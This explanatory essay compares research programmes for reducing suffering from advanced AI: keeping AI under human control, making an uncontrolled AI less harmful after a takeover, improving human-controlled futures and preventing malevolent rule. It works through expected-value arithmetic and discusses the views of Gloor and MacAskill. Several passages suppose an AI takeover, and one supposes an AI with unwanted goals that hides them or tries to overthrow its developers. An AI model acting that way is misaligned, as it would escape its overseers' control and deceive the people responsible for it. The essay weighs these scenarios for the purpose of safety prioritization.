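In the debate about extinction and better futures, the organizers defined extinction as the end of all intelligent life that came from Earth. If an AI killed everyone and then colonized space, that might not count as extinction. One participant therefore classed most work on AI risk as improving the future rather than preventing extinction. The table avoids this problem by sorting work by which part of the estimate it changes.

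| Programme | What it changes | When it is most valuable for reducing suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | The probability of takeover | Human control would involve much less suffering |
| Making uncontrolled AI less harmful | Suffering after a takeover | Takeover is likely, and traits from training survive it |
| Improving human-controlled futures | Suffering under human control | Control is likely, and early decisions last |
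| Widening moral concern | Mostly incidental suffering under human control | Control is likely, and people act on their concern |
| Preventing malevolent rule | The worst cases under human control | A few rulers account for much of the expected suffering |

With Tomasik's totals, making human control 1% less bad removes more suffering than making takeovers 1% less bad if the probability of takeover is below 52%. At 90%, making takeovers 1% less bad removes 1.9 units of suffering, compared with 0.2 for human control. People who are pessimistic about keeping control therefore have more reason to try to influence AIs that nobody will control.

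Such an AI might keep some of the habits it learned in training even if it stopped obeying people. Developers could try to remove spite, or give the AI wants that are easy to satisfy, so that it would have less reason to fight others for more resources. They could check instructions for accidental reversals, such as "fewest" where someone meant "most". They could also treat AI systems well enough that one with moderate but unwanted goals would admit to them and ask for something in return, instead of trying to overthrow its developers.

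The Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates on this kind of work, including research on malicious personas and surrogate goals. Its work on bargaining would also help if humans kept control. The Center for Reducing Suffering works on values and politics, including widening moral concern and reducing political polarization. Changing values and politics may be easier than predicting how future AIs will work, and advocates need less technical training.

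In 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill wrote a series of essays about improving the futures in which humanity survives. This goal can also appeal to classical utilitarians. Suppose humanity has a 70% chance of surviving but would then achieve only 20% of the possible value. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the possible value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. Neither is fully achievable, but the second leaves far more room for improvement. Projects might include political institutions that can represent digital minds, or AI advisers that help people think carefully about moral questions.

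Preventing malevolent rulers could matter even if they are unlikely. Suppose 2% of human-controlled futures have a ruler who causes 2,000 more units of suffering than anyone else would. This adds 40 units to the average suffering under human control. With a 70% chance of human control, halving the risk of such a ruler would remove 14 units of expected suffering, more than eight times as much as making human control 1% less bad. The benefit depends on the 2,000-unit figure, which nobody knows how to estimate.

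### Cooperation between value systems

People with different moral weights don't have to agree on one project. In the table of moral weights, lowering the probability of takeover by a percentage point is worth 8.8 to the classical utilitarian and −9.2 to the person with a weight of 100. If the second person successfully opposed that work, they would gain 9.2 by their own standards and the classical utilitarian would lose 8.8. If they instead made takeovers 1% less bad, they would gain 63 and the classical utilitarian would also benefit slightly.

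If both projects went ahead, together they would be worth about 9 to the classical utilitarian and about 52 to the suffering-focused person. Gloor recommended this approach in 2023, arguing that people concerned about the long-term future should choose projects that together make successful alignment more likely and reduce s-risks, even if some of them would increase s-risks on their own.

Cooperation also affects how people should try to solve a problem. Gloor imagines a future that is wonderful for nearly everyone, but in which a small part of the population suffers. People with almost any moral view would support ending the suffering and leaving everything else alone, while only a few would support preventing that entire future. He thinks people with suffering-focused views shouldn't increase the risk of extinction, and that those working to prevent extinction should support some targeted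 work on s-risks to offset the harm they may be causing by other people's standards.

Moral uncertainty leads to similar advice for a single person. Someone who can't decide between weights of 1 and 100 has reason to prefer work that looks good under both, such as research on avoiding the worst AI failures, and to avoid work that looks very harmful under one unless the benefit under the other is much larger. But gains and losses are hard to compare across moral views, because a unit of value for a classical utilitarian may not equal a unit for someone else.

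Gloor also suggests that people could agree to act on the views they would probably reach after long reflection, with each view weighted by how many people would reach it. Nobody would then gain by pushing their own view to everyone else's detriment, and people could spend less time arguing about population ethics. But they would need a reasonable idea of which views they would reach, and people who already feel certain of the answer would have less reason to join.
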